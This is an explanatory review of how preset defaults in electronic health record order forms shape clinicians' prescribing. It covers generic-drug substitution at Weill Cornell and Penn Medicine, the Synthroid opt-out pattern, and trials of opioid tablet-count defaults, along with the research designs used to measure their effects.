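# Preselected defaults in electronic health record order sets and prescribing

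## How a preset choice enters a clinical order

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which a clinic or hospital keeps its patients' records and clinicians order drugs, tests and monitoring. Unlike a paper prescription, which started blank, an electronic order form is often partly filled in by the software, with a number of tablets, a generic drug, or a tick beside a blood test. Each of these is a default, which takes effect if the clinician doesn't change it. Since about 2010, researchers have been changing these defaults and counting what prescribers then order.

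Prescribers are a useful case for studying experts whose job includes approving what a machine proposes. They have years of training and are legally responsible for what they sign. They can change most defaults without giving a reason, and the EHR records what they order, so researchers can count departures from the defaults across thousands of prescriptions instead of asking doctors what they think they do. The comparison is limited because a default is usually a fixed value that colleagues or a vendor chose in advance, and a pharmacist often reviews the order after the prescriber signs it. Someone approving a draft that a language model wrote for a particular patient has more to read and less idea of what to expect.

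### From search box to signature

A clinician who wants to send a patient home after minor surgery with a few days of an opioid painkiller starts by typing the first letters of the drug's name into the health record's search box. The results depend on the search's design. In *Computerized Prescriber Order Entry Medication Safety (CPOEMS)*, Schiff, Wright and colleagues examined ten ordering systems at six US healthcare organizations, with funding from the Food and Drug Administration. One system returned nothing for the brand name Plavix and found the drug only under its generic name, clopidogrel. In another, a search for ferrous sulfate, an iron supplement, matched 191 entries, but the list showed only 50 until the user scrolled to the bottom.

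The entry a prescriber picks can set not only the drug but also its strength and whether the tablet releases it immediately or slowly. Those details usually sit at the end of the name, where narrow columns cut them off. The prescriber then enters the dose and its unit. Some systems offer a menu of doses, or a whole "order sentence" with dose, route and frequency already filled in. The options are not always sensible, and one menu included half a capsule of the epilepsy drug Dilantin. Schiff and colleagues found a system in which the suggested doses of argatroban, an anticoagulant, had the proper unit, but users who typed a non-standard dose could not select that unit, which made non-standard doses harder to order correctly than suggested ones.

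Defaults can also fill in the quantity and duration of a prescription. In *Effect of an Electronic Health Record "Nudge" on Opioid Prescribing*, Ancker, Gossey and colleagues (2020) studied two New York organizations where typing the name of a short-acting opioid filled in a three-day supply of 12 tablets, taken 4 times a day. Prescribers could type over these values. Keeping the default took 9 keystrokes, and writing a longer prescription took 24. At one of the organizations, every opioid prescription had taken 24 keystrokes when the form was blank, so the redesign there reduced the typing only for prescriptions that kept the default.

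Hospital clinicians often start from an order set, a prepared list of orders for a common situation, such as admission, that they sign all at once. *The Impact of Changes to an Electronic Admission Order Set on Prescribing* (2020) describes an intensive care unit where staff used one order set to admit 259 of 314 patients over three months. Some boxes in an order set may already be ticked when the clinician opens it, and a single signature covers those orders as well as the ones the clinician ticked.

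### Five designs, and how an alert differs

The word "default" covers several arrangements, which leave the clinician with different amounts to do:

- Prefilled field: the form opens with a value in it, like the 12 tablets above.
- Preselected order: the box beside an item is already ticked, for example a blood test after a transfusion.
- Automatic substitution with an opt-out box: the clinician picks a brand-name drug and the prescription goes out for its generic equivalent, unless the clinician ticks "dispense as written", the instruction that the pharmacy must supply the named brand.
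- A list that displays only some options first: a Bristol hospital took starch, an intravenous fluid, off its template of common fluids, as Herbert, Bordeaux and colleagues (2013), in *Use of defaults on an electronic prescribing tool*, report, though doctors could still order it elsewhere in the system.
- Forced entry: the field starts blank and the clinician must fill it in before signing, as with dose, route and frequency in the surgical unit of *An Observational Study of the Impact of a Computerized Physician Order Entry*.

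Forced entry, which has no default, is included here for comparison because it shows what a clinician would write without a preset value to accept.

Unlike a default, an alert appears after the clinician has chosen something. It is a warning, usually about an interaction, an allergy or a dose. A clinician who agrees with a default doesn't have to do anything, but one who sees an interruptive alert must respond to it, even with good reason to carry on. Some prompts deliberately require more effort. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* describes a trial in which clinicians who prescribed an antibiotic for a respiratory infection were asked to write a justification, which would then appear in the patient's record.

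Inattention also has opposite effects with defaults and alerts. A hurried clinician who clicks past a default accepts the system's choice, while clicking past an alert leaves the clinician's own choice in place. The same behavior can therefore count as compliance in a study of defaults and noncompliance in a study of alerts. Reviews do not always separate the two. *Electronic Health Record Nudges and Health Care Quality and Outcomes* (Nguyen, Kunta and colleagues, 2024) counts both default dosages and alerts as "nudges", changes that steer a choice without removing the alternatives. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* (Raban, Gates and colleagues, 2023) excludes interruptive alerts.

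### Why people keep defaults

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why people tend to accept defaults, and these lead to different predictions about what an expert will do when the default is wrong, such as when the form shows 12 tablets and the patient needs 4.

The simplest reason clinicians keep a preset is that it saves them the effort of typing and of working out what they want. If this explanation is right, an expert will change the number when the error matters more than the effort of correcting it, so the remaining errors should be small. A prescriber would leave a preset of 12 tablets when 10 would have been enough, but would change it when 4 would have been enough. Making the preset easier to change should reduce its effect.

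A second reason is that people take the preset as an implied recommendation from whoever set it. A clinician who reads 12 as the considered view of a committee may defer to it even with time to spare, and should depart from it mainly where their own knowledge seems better than the committee's, so experience ought to matter a good deal. In *Surgeons’ Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions* (Chua, Thorne and colleagues, 2023), one resident said of the EHR, "We're very hardwired to believe Epic". A senior surgeon in the same interviews thought the implied recommendation influenced residents but not him or her. Responsibility also gives clinicians a reason to keep the preset. *Decision Science Can Inform Clinical Trade-Offs Regarding Cardiotoxic Cancer Treatments* points out that whoever departs from the default takes on more of the blame if things go badly.

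The preset may also serve as a starting point for judgment. For example, an expert clinician who would have entered 4 in a blank field sees that a preset of 12 is too many, but lowers it only to 8. The number is still too high, yet this would count as a success in a study that measures only whether the clinician changed the field.

Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Partitioning Default Effects*, tested a related idea, that the default becomes the reference point against which people weigh the alternative. They asked 190 adults to imagine that a contractor had fitted their home with one of two kinds of light bulb and would swap it at no charge. The share choosing the cheap, inefficient bulb was 43.8% when it was already installed and 20.2% when the efficient bulb was. Participants listed their thoughts before choosing, and thoughts favoring the installed bulb were more numerous and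 came earlier. This difference statistically accounted for the default's effect. Participants' ratings of how much ease or the contractor's apparent wishes had influenced them did not predict who kept the default, but this is weak evidence against effort and advice as explanations, because people may not know what influenced them.

Other evidence suggests a larger role for implied advice. In *Default as advice*, an experiment with 1,076 people on hypothetical Dutch pension choices, preselecting an option shifted choices by 19 to 28 percentage points, and by 11 to 22 points when the experimenters removed the implied advice. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, had two coders rate 58 sets of results for the mechanisms each default was likely to trigger. Defaults that looked like a recommendation or the status quo had larger effects, but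 those that saved more effort did not. The team warns against relying heavily on the effort finding because few of the experiments varied how hard it was to leave the default. EHR designs do vary this, as the 9 and 24 keystrokes show, so effort may matter more in a clinic than in the laboratory.

The remaining explanation is inattention, which is the most worrying because a clinician who has not looked at the number would sign for 120 tablets as readily as for 12. Expertise would not prevent the error, because the clinician never applies it. Chua and colleagues interviewed 16 ear, nose and throat surgeons a year after their hospital cut the default number of opioid doses after tonsillectomy from 30 to 12 without announcing the change. None had noticed, including the ten who had signed at least one prescription for 12 doses, and several of those ten believed the new default had not affected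 them. This does not quite prove that nobody read the number, because 11 of the 16 were residents on three-month rotations, and some may never have seen the old default. Time pressure probably makes the problem worse. In four experiments reported in *The Limits of Defaults*, White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021) found that short decision times strengthened default effects.

Inattention overlaps with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without the checking one would otherwise do. *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support*, a study of hospital pharmacists and physicians, describes how this might happen with default orders: the physician recognizes the usual regimen, assumes by association that it is correct, and doesn't check it against the patient's needs. Missing warnings can have a similar effect. Schiff and colleagues found that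 users expect the software to warn them of a bad dose and can take the absence of a warning as reassurance, even when no warning exists for that order. Because clinicians also make mistakes on blank forms, a single wrong default that a clinician signed does not establish automation bias. To show it, a researcher would have to find more unchecked errors with the preset than without it.

### How the studies measure an effect

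The cheapest design is the before-and-after comparison, in which researchers count orders for some months, change the preset, and count again. This design can't separate the effect of the preset from the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime. The intensive care study compared 100 patients before a revision of its order set with 100 after it. One revision moved the fluid lactated Ringer's to the top of a list to encourage its use, but orders for it fell from 17% of patients to 4%. Orders for the alternative fluid also fell, possibly because the later patients needed less fluid overall. Some researchers strengthen the design by switching the default back and checking whether ordering returns to its old level.

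US opioid prescribing was already falling when hospitals began changing their presets, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have counted improvement that was coming anyway as an effect of the preset. Ancker and colleagues therefore used an interrupted time series. They calculated the share of prescriptions that were short every two weeks over four years, fitted a trend line to the period before the change, and estimated whether the line jumped or changed slope when the new default was introduced.

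Difference-in-differences deals with the same problem by adding a comparison group. The estimate is the change in the group that got the new default minus the change in the other group over the same period. If short prescriptions rise from 20% to 50% in clinics with the new preset and from 20% to 30% in clinics without it, the estimate is 30 minus 10, or 20 percentage points. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new default. Researchers can use earlier data to make this assumption plausible, but they cannot prove it.

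A randomized trial avoids that assumption by assigning the default at random. Trials often randomize whole clinics or groups of clinicians, partly because colleagues share habits and software settings. Nguyen and colleagues collected 54 randomized trials in primary care, 34 of which randomized groups in this way. But 37 of the 54 combined the EHR change with something else, such as training, so the effect of the software alone is hard to isolate. Hospital evidence on defaults is more limited. Raban and colleagues reviewed 18 studies, and none of the nine default changes in them was tested in a randomized trial. The only randomized study tested the display of prices.

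### Acceptance and selective opting out

All these designs can show that a preset changed what clinicians ordered. A high acceptance rate cannot show whether the clinicians were careless, because the default may be right. For example, three clinicians might each see the same 100 patients, for 10 of whom the default is wrong.

| Clinician | Defaults accepted | Opts out where the default is wrong (10 patients) | Opts out where it is right (90 patients) |
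|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every order | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Opts out at random, one time in ten | 90 | 1 | 9 |
| Never looks | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The first two clinicians have identical acceptance rates, but the second is useless as a check. If the default suited all 100 patients, the first and third would be the indistinguishable pair.

Selective opting out, meaning departing from a default mainly when it is wrong for the patient, is the more informative measure. It is calculated as the opt-out rate where the default is wrong minus the opt-out rate where it is right. The careful clinician scores 100 percentage points and the other two score zero. The measure does not capture whether the replacement value was any better, which matters if clinicians adjust too little from the number they were shown.

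An EHR log records that a clinician changed 12 tablets to 20, but not whether the patient needed 20. Someone has to judge that independently by reading the chart or following up with the patient. Researchers who study alerts sometimes do this by asking experts to review whether each warning was rightly dismissed. The Michigan team set its tonsillectomy default at 12 doses, based on data about how much patients had taken, to meet most patients' needs. Some patients would need a different number, so a 100% acceptance rate would have suggested that clinicians were not adjusting the default for them.

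## Generic drugs substituted for brand names at Weill Cornell and Penn Medicine

A generic drug is a cheaper, therapeutically equivalent version of a brand-name drug. Doctors often write the brand name anyway, and two US academic medical centers, Weill Cornell in New York and Penn Medicine in Philadelphia, tried to change this by altering the order form. The choice is simple because the form has only two settings, brand or generic, and a doctor can switch between them with about one click.

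### The Weill Cornell redesign

Before November 2009, a clinician at Weill Cornell's outpatient practices typed part of a drug's name into the EHR and chose from the names that matched. Someone who typed a brand name got the brand, and had to know the generic name to find the generic. Malhotra, Ancker and colleagues (2012), in *Promoting Generic Medication prescribing by Order Interface Redesign*, describe what happened after the hospital reprogrammed the form:

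1. The clinician searches for a brand, for example the cholesterol drug Lipitor, and the results now include its generic equivalent, atorvastatin.
2. If the clinician selects the brand, the software replaces it with the generic and leaves the brand name visible in parentheses.
3. If the clinician does nothing more, the prescription goes out for the generic.
4. One extra click, on "dispense as written", restores the brand.

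Clinicians no longer had to remember generic names, a task Malhotra and colleagues considered a large part of the problem. Manufacturers choose brand names to be memorable, while generic names are hard to recall. Wang and Groene (2020), in *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, call this salience bias and describe it as the usual assumption behind generic defaults. If that assumption is right, many doctors who write "Lipitor" have no preference for the brand and are only using the name they know.

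The Weill Cornell team compared the year before the redesign with the year after it. The 886 clinicians who prescribed in both years wrote close to a million new prescriptions, not counting renewals, which did not pass through the new form. Generics rose from 28.2% to 65.2% of new prescriptions. In a third of all orders, the clinician selected a brand and the software switched it to a generic. In only 2.1% of orders, clinicians used "dispense as written" to keep a brand that had a generic equivalent.

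A generic rate of 65.2% looks low for a default that clinicians so rarely rejected. The explanation is that the total includes drugs with no generic equivalent, which the software could not replace. The published percentages imply roughly this breakdown of every 100 new prescriptions in the year after the redesign:

| What the clinician selected | What the prescription said | Prescriptions per 100 |
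|---|---|---|
| A generic | Generic | 32 |
| A brand with a generic equivalent | Generic, after the software switched it | 33 |
| A brand with a generic equivalent | Brand, after the clinician opted out | 2 |
| A brand with no generic equivalent | Brand | 33 |

In a second paper, published in 2016, Malhotra and colleagues counted only drugs that had a generic equivalent. By that measure, the generic rate rose from 39.7% to 95.9%. The 2012 figures give nearly the same result without the last row of the table, with generics making up 65 of the remaining 67 prescriptions, or about 97%. The lower pair of percentages describes the effect on the hospital's prescribing as a whole, including drugs for which clinicians had no generic option.

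The published opt-out rate of 2.1% is a share of all prescriptions, including those where clinicians selected a generic themselves and had no substitution to reverse. The software replaced a brand in about 35 of every 100 prescriptions, and clinicians reversed about two of those 35 replacements, or 6%. That rate is still low, but it is fairer to compare with opt-out rates for other defaults.

The same breakdown suggests that the redesign barely changed what clinicians selected. They chose generics themselves in about 32% of prescriptions in the year after the redesign, compared with 28.2% before it. Almost all of the increase in generic prescribing came from the software replacing brand names with generics, which clinicians then signed for. The small rise in clinicians' own generic selections may have come from the new search results, which listed generics alongside brands, or from brands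 that lost patent protection during the study.

### Two designs at Penn Medicine

Penn Medicine tried two defaults, with very different results. It introduced the first in January 2012 in two general internal medicine clinics. Until then, a search for a brand name had returned brands followed by their generic equivalents. The new display showed only the generics, and doctors had to click another tab to see the brands. Two family medicine clinics kept the old display and served as the comparison group.

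*Using default options within the electronic health record to increase the prescribing* (2014) reports results for three drug classes: beta-blockers, which treat heart disease and high blood pressure; statins, which lower cholesterol; and proton-pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. Internal medicine doctors already prescribed generics 75% to 80% of the time, and family medicine doctors 81% to 86%. The difference-in-differences estimate for the three classes combined was an increase in generic prescribing of 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 2.2 to 8.7).

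The gain was 10.5 points for beta-blockers and 4.0 for statins. For proton-pump inhibitors, the estimate was 2.1 points, with an interval from −3.7 to 8.0, so the data are consistent with no effect and also with a larger gain than the one for statins. Fully qualified physicians showed a similar pattern when the researchers analyzed them separately. The estimates for residents, who made up 166 of the 204 internal medicine doctors, were too imprecise to show whether they responded differently.

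In November 2014, Penn changed the prescribing default across all specialties in its health system. *Generic medication prescription rates after health system-wide redesign of default options* (2016) describes how Penn added a "dispense as written" checkbox to the prescription screen. If the doctor left it blank, the prescription went out for the generic, much as at Weill Cornell. The researchers tracked oral drugs for ten common conditions. According to Penn Medicine, the generic prescribing rate rose immediately from 75% to more than 98%.

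| Design | How the doctor gets the brand | Change in generic prescribing |
|---|---|---|
| Weill Cornell, 2009: the software replaces a selected brand | Click "dispense as written" | 39.7% to 95.9% of prescriptions for drugs with a generic equivalent |
| Penn, 2012: the search shows only generics at first | Open another tab and select the brand | 5.4 points more than in the comparison clinics |
| Penn, 2014: the prescription goes out as generic | Tick "dispense as written" | 75% to over 98% |

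The two Penn results are not strictly comparable, because the studies covered different doctors and drugs and only the first had a comparison group. But both started from a generic rate of roughly 75% to 80%, so both rates could have risen by 20 points or more. The checkbox achieved nearly all of the possible increase, and the new display achieved about a quarter of it. A doctor who wanted the brand needed about one extra click in either design, so the effort of opting out does not explain this gap well.

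A likelier explanation is the stage at which each default took effect. A doctor who searched for Lipitor under the 2012 display saw atorvastatin and had to recognize it as the same drug. If the doctor didn't recognize it, or was set on the brand, opening the other tab was the obvious way to finish the search. Under the 2014 design, the doctor could pick the familiar name, and the software changed the order to the generic. To get the brand, the doctor then had to return to a decision that already felt finished. The Weill Cornell data fit this account, because clinicians there kept selecting brands and let about 94% of the substitutions stand.

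Opting out was also a bigger commitment with the "dispense as written" box, because checking it tells the pharmacist not to substitute, while opening a tab commits the doctor to nothing. A doctor who mildly prefers a familiar name may hesitate to give that instruction. Doctors may also take the label to mean that the generic is the normal choice and that a brand needs a reason, which would make the default partly an implied recommendation. To separate these explanations, researchers could keep the automatic substitution and vary the wording beside the box, for example by comparing "dispense as written" with "use brand name".

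Both explanations assume that the doctor noticed the substitution. Inattention would also produce a 98% acceptance rate, because a doctor who ignored the screen after picking a drug would still have signed for the generic. Penn's results for one drug provide some evidence on whether doctors noticed.

### The Synthroid exception

Synthroid is a brand of levothyroxine, a hormone that doctors prescribe for an underactive thyroid. Penn's physicians opted out of the generic about 2% of the time for most drugs, but 22% of the time for Synthroid. Many of them had evidently noticed the default and knew how to reverse it. They may still have paid little attention to the checkbox when they prescribed other drugs, but a general lack of awareness that they could opt out can't explain why they usually accepted the generic for those drugs.

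This looks like selective opting out only if the generic was the wrong choice for those patients, and experts disagree about that. The American Thyroid Association advises doctors to prescribe brand-name levothyroxine or keep the patient on the same generic preparation, because small differences in dose can matter. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers approved generics interchangeable. Its *A Real-World Case Study of Levothyroxine Use Addresses Institutional Concerns* cites a 2022 study of more than 15,000 patients in which those who switched between generics had the same average thyroid function as those who did not. Direct comparisons of brand and generic have given mixed results. *Comparative Effectiveness of Generic vs Brand-Name Levothyroxine in Achieving Normal Thyrotropin Levels* (2020) found similar hormone levels in new patients on either, while a study described in HCPLive's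 *Branded Levothyroxine Bests Generic for Hypothyroidism* found inadequate treatment about one to three percentage points less common with Synthroid.

According to NEJM Journal Watch, the association made its recommendation in 2014, the same year Penn introduced its checkbox and before the 2020 and 2022 studies. A Penn physician who ticked the box for a patient doing well on Synthroid was therefore following specialist advice at the time. Penn Medicine's announcement supported the physicians, presenting a difference in hormone levels between Synthroid and its generic as a known fact. In the FDA's view, most of those opt-outs added cost without helping the patient. The prescribing records are the same whichever view is right, so whether the 22% counts as good judgment depends on who decides when the default was wrong.

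A single opt-out rate for the whole health system also can't show why physicians opted out. If they were following the association's advice, they should have opted out mainly for patients already stable on Synthroid and less often for new patients, who could start on a generic and stay with it. If they were acting out of habit, some would have ticked the box for nearly every thyroid patient and others for almost none. If patients were asking for the brand, the rate should have varied with what they had to pay for it. Penn could in principle distinguish these explanations by linking each opt-out to the patient's earlier prescriptions, the prescriber and the patient's insurance.

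National pharmacy data suggest that all three could play a part. *Factors Associated With Prescriptions for Branded Medications* (Socal, Bai and Anderson, 2021) analyzed 169 million claims from 2017 under Medicare Part D, the drug coverage in the US public insurance program for older people. The claims covered 224 drugs sold in both brand and generic forms, and each had a code for why the pharmacy dispensed that version. Among claims for brands, 16.9% were coded as the prescriber's request and 13.5% as the patient's. The true share for patients may be higher, because if a patient asks the doctor for the brand and the doctor specifies it, the claim would be coded as the prescriber's request.

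Prescribers requested the brand most often, as a share of brand claims, for drugs where a clinical reason is easy to see. Eight of the top ten drugs by this measure treat epilepsy, and another prevents rejection of a transplanted organ. Doctors generally avoid switching patients between versions of an epilepsy drug, because a small change in how much the body absorbs can cause toxic effects or bring seizures back. This suggests that clinical judgment accounts for some requests for brands.

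But such requests were rare even for epilepsy drugs. Only 2.0% of claims for ordinary tablets of the epilepsy drug lamotrigine were for the brand, and prescribers had requested about four-fifths of those. Penn's 22% for Synthroid is so much higher that concern about small dose differences probably does not explain all of it. Habit and patients' attachment to a familiar tablet may explain some of the rest. The comparison is rough, partly because the price gap for lamotrigine would discourage many doctors and patients from insisting on the brand even if they had clinical concerns. Medicare spent an average of $1,048 per claim on the brand-name tablets and about $5 on the generic.

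### What patients received

The studies at both hospitals counted the prescriptions doctors wrote, but pharmacists can change the product before the patient gets it. Socal and colleagues explain that every US state allows or requires pharmacists to fill a brand-name prescription with a generic, unless the prescriber forbids it or the patient prefers the brand. A Weill Cornell patient whose doctor wrote "Lipitor" before the redesign might have gone home with a generic anyway, if one was available. In the 2017 Medicare data, 95.1% of claims for drugs sold in both brand-name and generic forms were for generics.

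The rise from 39.7% to 95.9% at Weill Cornell probably overstates the change in what patients took, perhaps by a wide margin, because pharmacists would have replaced some of the brand-name drugs with generics anyway. The hospital's software spared pharmacists that substitution and patients the surprise of an unfamiliar name on the bottle. But an estimate of savings would be too high if it treated every brand-name prescription as a brand-name purchase.

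Pharmacy data also help explain the low opt-out rates. Socal and colleagues cite a 2009 study of 5.6 million prescriptions under employers' health plans, in which prescribers had ruled out substitution for 2.7%. That is close to the 2.1% of new prescriptions at Weill Cornell and the 2% for most drugs at Penn. The groups of patients and drugs differ, so the match may be partly a coincidence. Still, it suggests that the defaults stopped few doctors who firmly wanted a brand from prescribing it. The brand names that disappeared were mostly ones that doctors had written without minding whether the patient got the brand or a generic.

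Under the old form, a doctor could write "Lipitor" and still let the pharmacist supply atorvastatin. In both checkbox designs, a doctor who wanted to keep the brand name on the prescription also had to forbid substitution. Doctors wrote fewer brand prescriptions after the redesign, but each was more likely to result in the patient receiving the brand.

### Two and a half years later

Olshan and colleagues checked Penn's prescribing again two and a half years after the checkbox appeared and found that the increase had lasted. That was long enough for doctors to tire of the substitution and start ticking the box by reflex, or to hear complaints from patients, but neither caused enough of a return to brand names to affect the overall rate.

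The software substitutes the generic again with every prescription, so the result doesn't show that doctors had come to prefer generics. At Weill Cornell, clinicians still selected brands in large numbers throughout the first year. If a hospital removed the default, its doctors might soon go back to writing the names they remembered. Switching it off in some clinics for a few months would show whether they had learned to prescribe generics without it.

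Penn Medicine's *Default Options to Increase Generic Prescribing Rates* estimates that the change saved more than $32 million over the two and a half years. That figure may be too high if it doesn't account for generics that pharmacists would have supplied anyway. The summary also mistakenly attributes the rise from 75% to 98% to the pilot that displayed only generics. That pilot raised the rate by about five points, and the large increase came with the checkbox.

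### How strong the evidence is

None of these studies randomized doctors or clinics. The Weill Cornell study compared one year with the next and had no comparison group, so expiring patents or pressure from insurers could have contributed to the rise in generic prescribing. Penn introduced its checkbox throughout the health system at once, so there were no similar clinics without it to compare. The researchers could have looked for a comparison within the same clinics. *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior* did this, using levothyroxine prescriptions as the comparison for a new default length for statin prescriptions.

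Even so, the substitution almost certainly caused most of the increase. At Penn the rate rose immediately, whereas patents expire one drug at a time. The Weill Cornell evidence is stronger because the software recorded each clinician's selection before switching it, so Malhotra and colleagues could count the affected prescriptions directly rather than infer the effect from a trend. This count could be too high if clinicians picked brands more freely because they knew the software would replace them. There is little sign of that, since clinicians also selected slightly more generics themselves than in the year before.

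Acceptance rates of 96% to 98% are weak evidence of how doctors would treat a default that was often wrong or that conflicted with their judgment. For most drugs, doctors had little reason to object to a generic. It usually costs the patient less, and Malhotra and colleagues cite evidence that patients are more likely to keep taking it. Accepting the substitution without thinking would rarely have harmed anyone, and a pharmacist might have made the same change later.

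The Synthroid result is the only one here in which more than a few physicians opted out of the default, and without chart reviews we can't tell whether they did so for the right patients. Malhotra and colleagues suggested excluding drugs from automatic substitution if small differences in dose can cause harm, so that safety would depend less on each physician's vigilance. Penn included levothyroxine in its default, so physicians who wanted their patients to stay on Synthroid had to remember to tick the box.

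## Preset tablet counts for opioid prescriptions

Clinicians can change a default tablet count by any amount, whereas they can only accept or reject a generic drug, so studies of opioid quantities can show how far prescribers move from a default as well as how often. Patients often have opioids left over, which they or someone else may misuse, but too small a prescription can leave a patient in pain. Hospitals have chosen very different defaults. George (2020), in *Opioid Rx Drop When Default EMR Settings Change*, reports a national survey in which a tenth of emergency departments had a default of 30 tablets. Kit Delgado, the University of Pennsylvania emergency physician whose team ran the survey, called that far too high.

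### A default of 10 and an unchanged average

In 2015, two of Penn's emergency departments replaced a homegrown record system, in which clinicians had to type the number of tablets. In the new system, a search for an opioid brought up an order for 10 tablets, with an order for 20 listed below it. Clinicians could edit either number, or click on "Database Lookup", where the default was 28. Delgado, Shofer and colleagues (2018), in *Association between Electronic Medical Record Implementation of Default Opioid Prescription Quantities*, compared 3,264 prescriptions from before and after the switch. All were for the departments' most common opioid, a tablet combining oxycodone with acetaminophen (paracetamol). Delgado and colleagues give this breakdown:

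| Tablets prescribed | Blank field | Default of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 20.4% | 15.4% |
| 10 | 20.6% | 43.3% |
| 11 to 19 | 33.5% | 20.1% |
| 20 | 22.8% | 16.1% |
| More than 20 | 2.8% | 5.1% |

Prescriptions for exactly 10 tablets more than doubled, yet the mean number of tablets did not change significantly, because clinicians switched to the default from smaller quantities as well as larger ones. Suppose that prescriptions for under 10 tablets averaged 6, those for 11 to 19 averaged 15, and those for over 20 averaged 28. Out of every 100 prescriptions, about 13 fewer were for 11 to 19 tablets and 7 fewer were for 20. If clinicians wrote 10 instead, the total would fall by about 134 tablets. But 5 fewer were for under 10 and 2 more were for over 20, which would add back about 61. The net reduction would be roughly 0.7 tablets per prescription, from a starting average of about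 14, which is too small for the study to distinguish from chance. A few more prescriptions for 40 or 60 tablets would have offset it.

The increase in large prescriptions came almost entirely from the other default, the 28 tablets behind "Database Lookup". Among prescriptions for more than 20 tablets, the share for exactly 28 rose from 4% before the switch to half afterward. Prescriptions for any other number above 20 stayed just below 3% of the total. Some clinicians who rejected 10 tablets had apparently clicked through to the lookup and accepted 28. Their choices would look like independent decisions in a log that recorded only departures from the default of 10.

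The departments replaced their whole record system, so more changed than the default tablet count. One department switched four weeks before the other. Delgado and colleagues compared the two over those weeks and estimated that the switch increased the share of prescriptions written for 10 tablets by 27.8 percentage points. The comparison makes it unlikely that a general shift in opioid prescribing caused the increase, but it doesn't separate the effect of the default from that of the rest of the new software. The researchers recommended that hospitals set a default at the lowest quantity their clinicians already prescribe, so that it doesn't increase anyone's prescriptions.

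### Defaults that changed every four weeks

In a study published in 2020, Juan Carlos Montoy and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) randomly varied the default number of tablets while keeping the software the same. They ran it in the emergency departments of UCSF Medical Center and Highland Hospital, a trauma center in Oakland. The usual default was 20 tablets at UCSF and 12 at Highland. During five four-week blocks, the researchers replaced these with 5, 10, 15 or a blank field that the prescriber had to fill in, randomly choosing the setting for each of three common opioids separately. According to the study's registration, UCSF's *EMR Defaults to Nudge Opioid Prescribing*, they didn't announce the changes or tell prescribers about the study.

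The analysis covered 4,320 prescriptions by 104 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, including eight weeks on the usual defaults before the experiment and eight weeks after it. Healio's *Default EMR settings improve opioid prescribing practices* (2020) reports that prescribers wrote 0.19 more tablets (95% confidence interval, 0.15 to 0.22) for each tablet added to the default. Cutting a default by 10 tablets would reduce the average prescription by about 1.9 tablets. HCPLive's *Altering EHR Settings Reduces Amount of Prescribed Opioids* (2020) reports that the estimate fell to 0.08 when the researchers adjusted for other factors, which implies a reduction of 0.8 tablets. The average prescription before the experiment was 14.8 tablets, so on either estimate prescribers chose most of the number themselves.

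An average effect of 0.19 could arise in two ways. Prescribers might accept the default in about a fifth of cases and ignore it in the rest, or they might all start from their own number and move it a fifth of the way toward the default. The difference matters when a default is badly wrong. If someone mistakenly set it to 100, acceptance would send about a fifth of patients home with 100 tablets, while partial adjustment would give every patient somewhat too many. The jump in prescriptions for exactly 10 tablets at Penn suggests that acceptance accounts for much of the effect, but Penn's clinicians may have accepted 10 because it was close to what they would have written anyway. Montoy's defaults were also all plausible amounts, so the study can't show what prescribers would do with an absurd one.

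The effect was also uneven. Montoy and colleagues compared all six settings in pairs, and the lower default went with fewer tablets in 8 of the 15 comparisons. Six showed no difference and one went the other way. Healio lists how each setting compared with a default of 20:

| Default | Tablets prescribed, compared with a default of 20 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.9 fewer |
| 12 | 2.5 fewer |
| Blank | 2.0 fewer |
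| 15 | 1.1 fewer |
| 10 | 1.2 fewer |

Lowering the default from 15 to 10 made almost no difference, whereas lowering it from 10 to 5 reduced the quantity prescribed by another 1.8 tablets. Oddly, prescribers wrote 1.4 more tablets with a default of 10 than with a default of 12, probably because the researchers never assigned 12 or 20 at random. Highland used 12 and UCSF used 20 outside the experimental blocks, so comparisons involving either number also reflect differences between the hospitals' patients and prescribing habits. The randomized comparisons are limited too, because nearly 79% of the prescriptions were for a single drug with only five monthly blocks, and anything unusual about one of those months could have affected the result.

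Fernandez (2020) reports in *Opioid Prescriptions Affected by Computer Settings* that the researchers considered the risk of harm to patients very low, and that prescribers could enter any number they thought right. That reasoning relies on prescribers raising the preset number when a patient needed more tablets. The study didn't track undertreated pain or return visits, as George notes, so it did not test this.

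### The Bronx trial

Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, tested a default of 10 tablets in a much larger trial at Montefiore Medical Center in New York. They randomized 32 primary care clinics and four emergency departments. Half got the new default, and the others kept the existing form, where the default was usually 30 tablets or blank, depending on the product. The researchers tracked prescribing from six months before the change to 18 months after. They counted each patient's first new opioid prescription, excluding people with cancer and anyone who had received an opioid in the previous six months. The sample included 21,331 patients and 490 prescribers.

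Randomizing only 36 sites left the groups somewhat different from the start. The biggest emergency department got the new default, for example, while the three smaller ones served as controls. Before the change, 38.3% of prescriptions at the intervention sites were for 10 tablets or fewer, against 28.4% at the control sites. A direct comparison afterward would have mixed this existing gap with the effect of the default. Bachhuber and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed:

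| Prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with the new default | 38.3% | 54.1% | +15.8 points |
| Control sites | 28.4% | 36.0% | +7.6 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | 8.2 points |

Small prescriptions rose by 15.8 points at the intervention sites and by 7.6 points at the control sites, which did not have the default. After adjusting for differences among sites, prescribers and patients, the researchers estimated the default's effect at 7.6 points (95% confidence interval, 6.1 to 9.2), which matches the control sites' change only by coincidence. A before-and-after study at the intervention sites alone would have put the effect at 15.8 points, about twice this estimate.

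After the change, 54 of every 100 prescriptions at the intervention sites were for 10 tablets or fewer. About 38 would have been that small at the old rate, the general trend accounts for about 8 more, and the default accounts for roughly the remaining 8. Prescribers chose more tablets than the default for the other 46.

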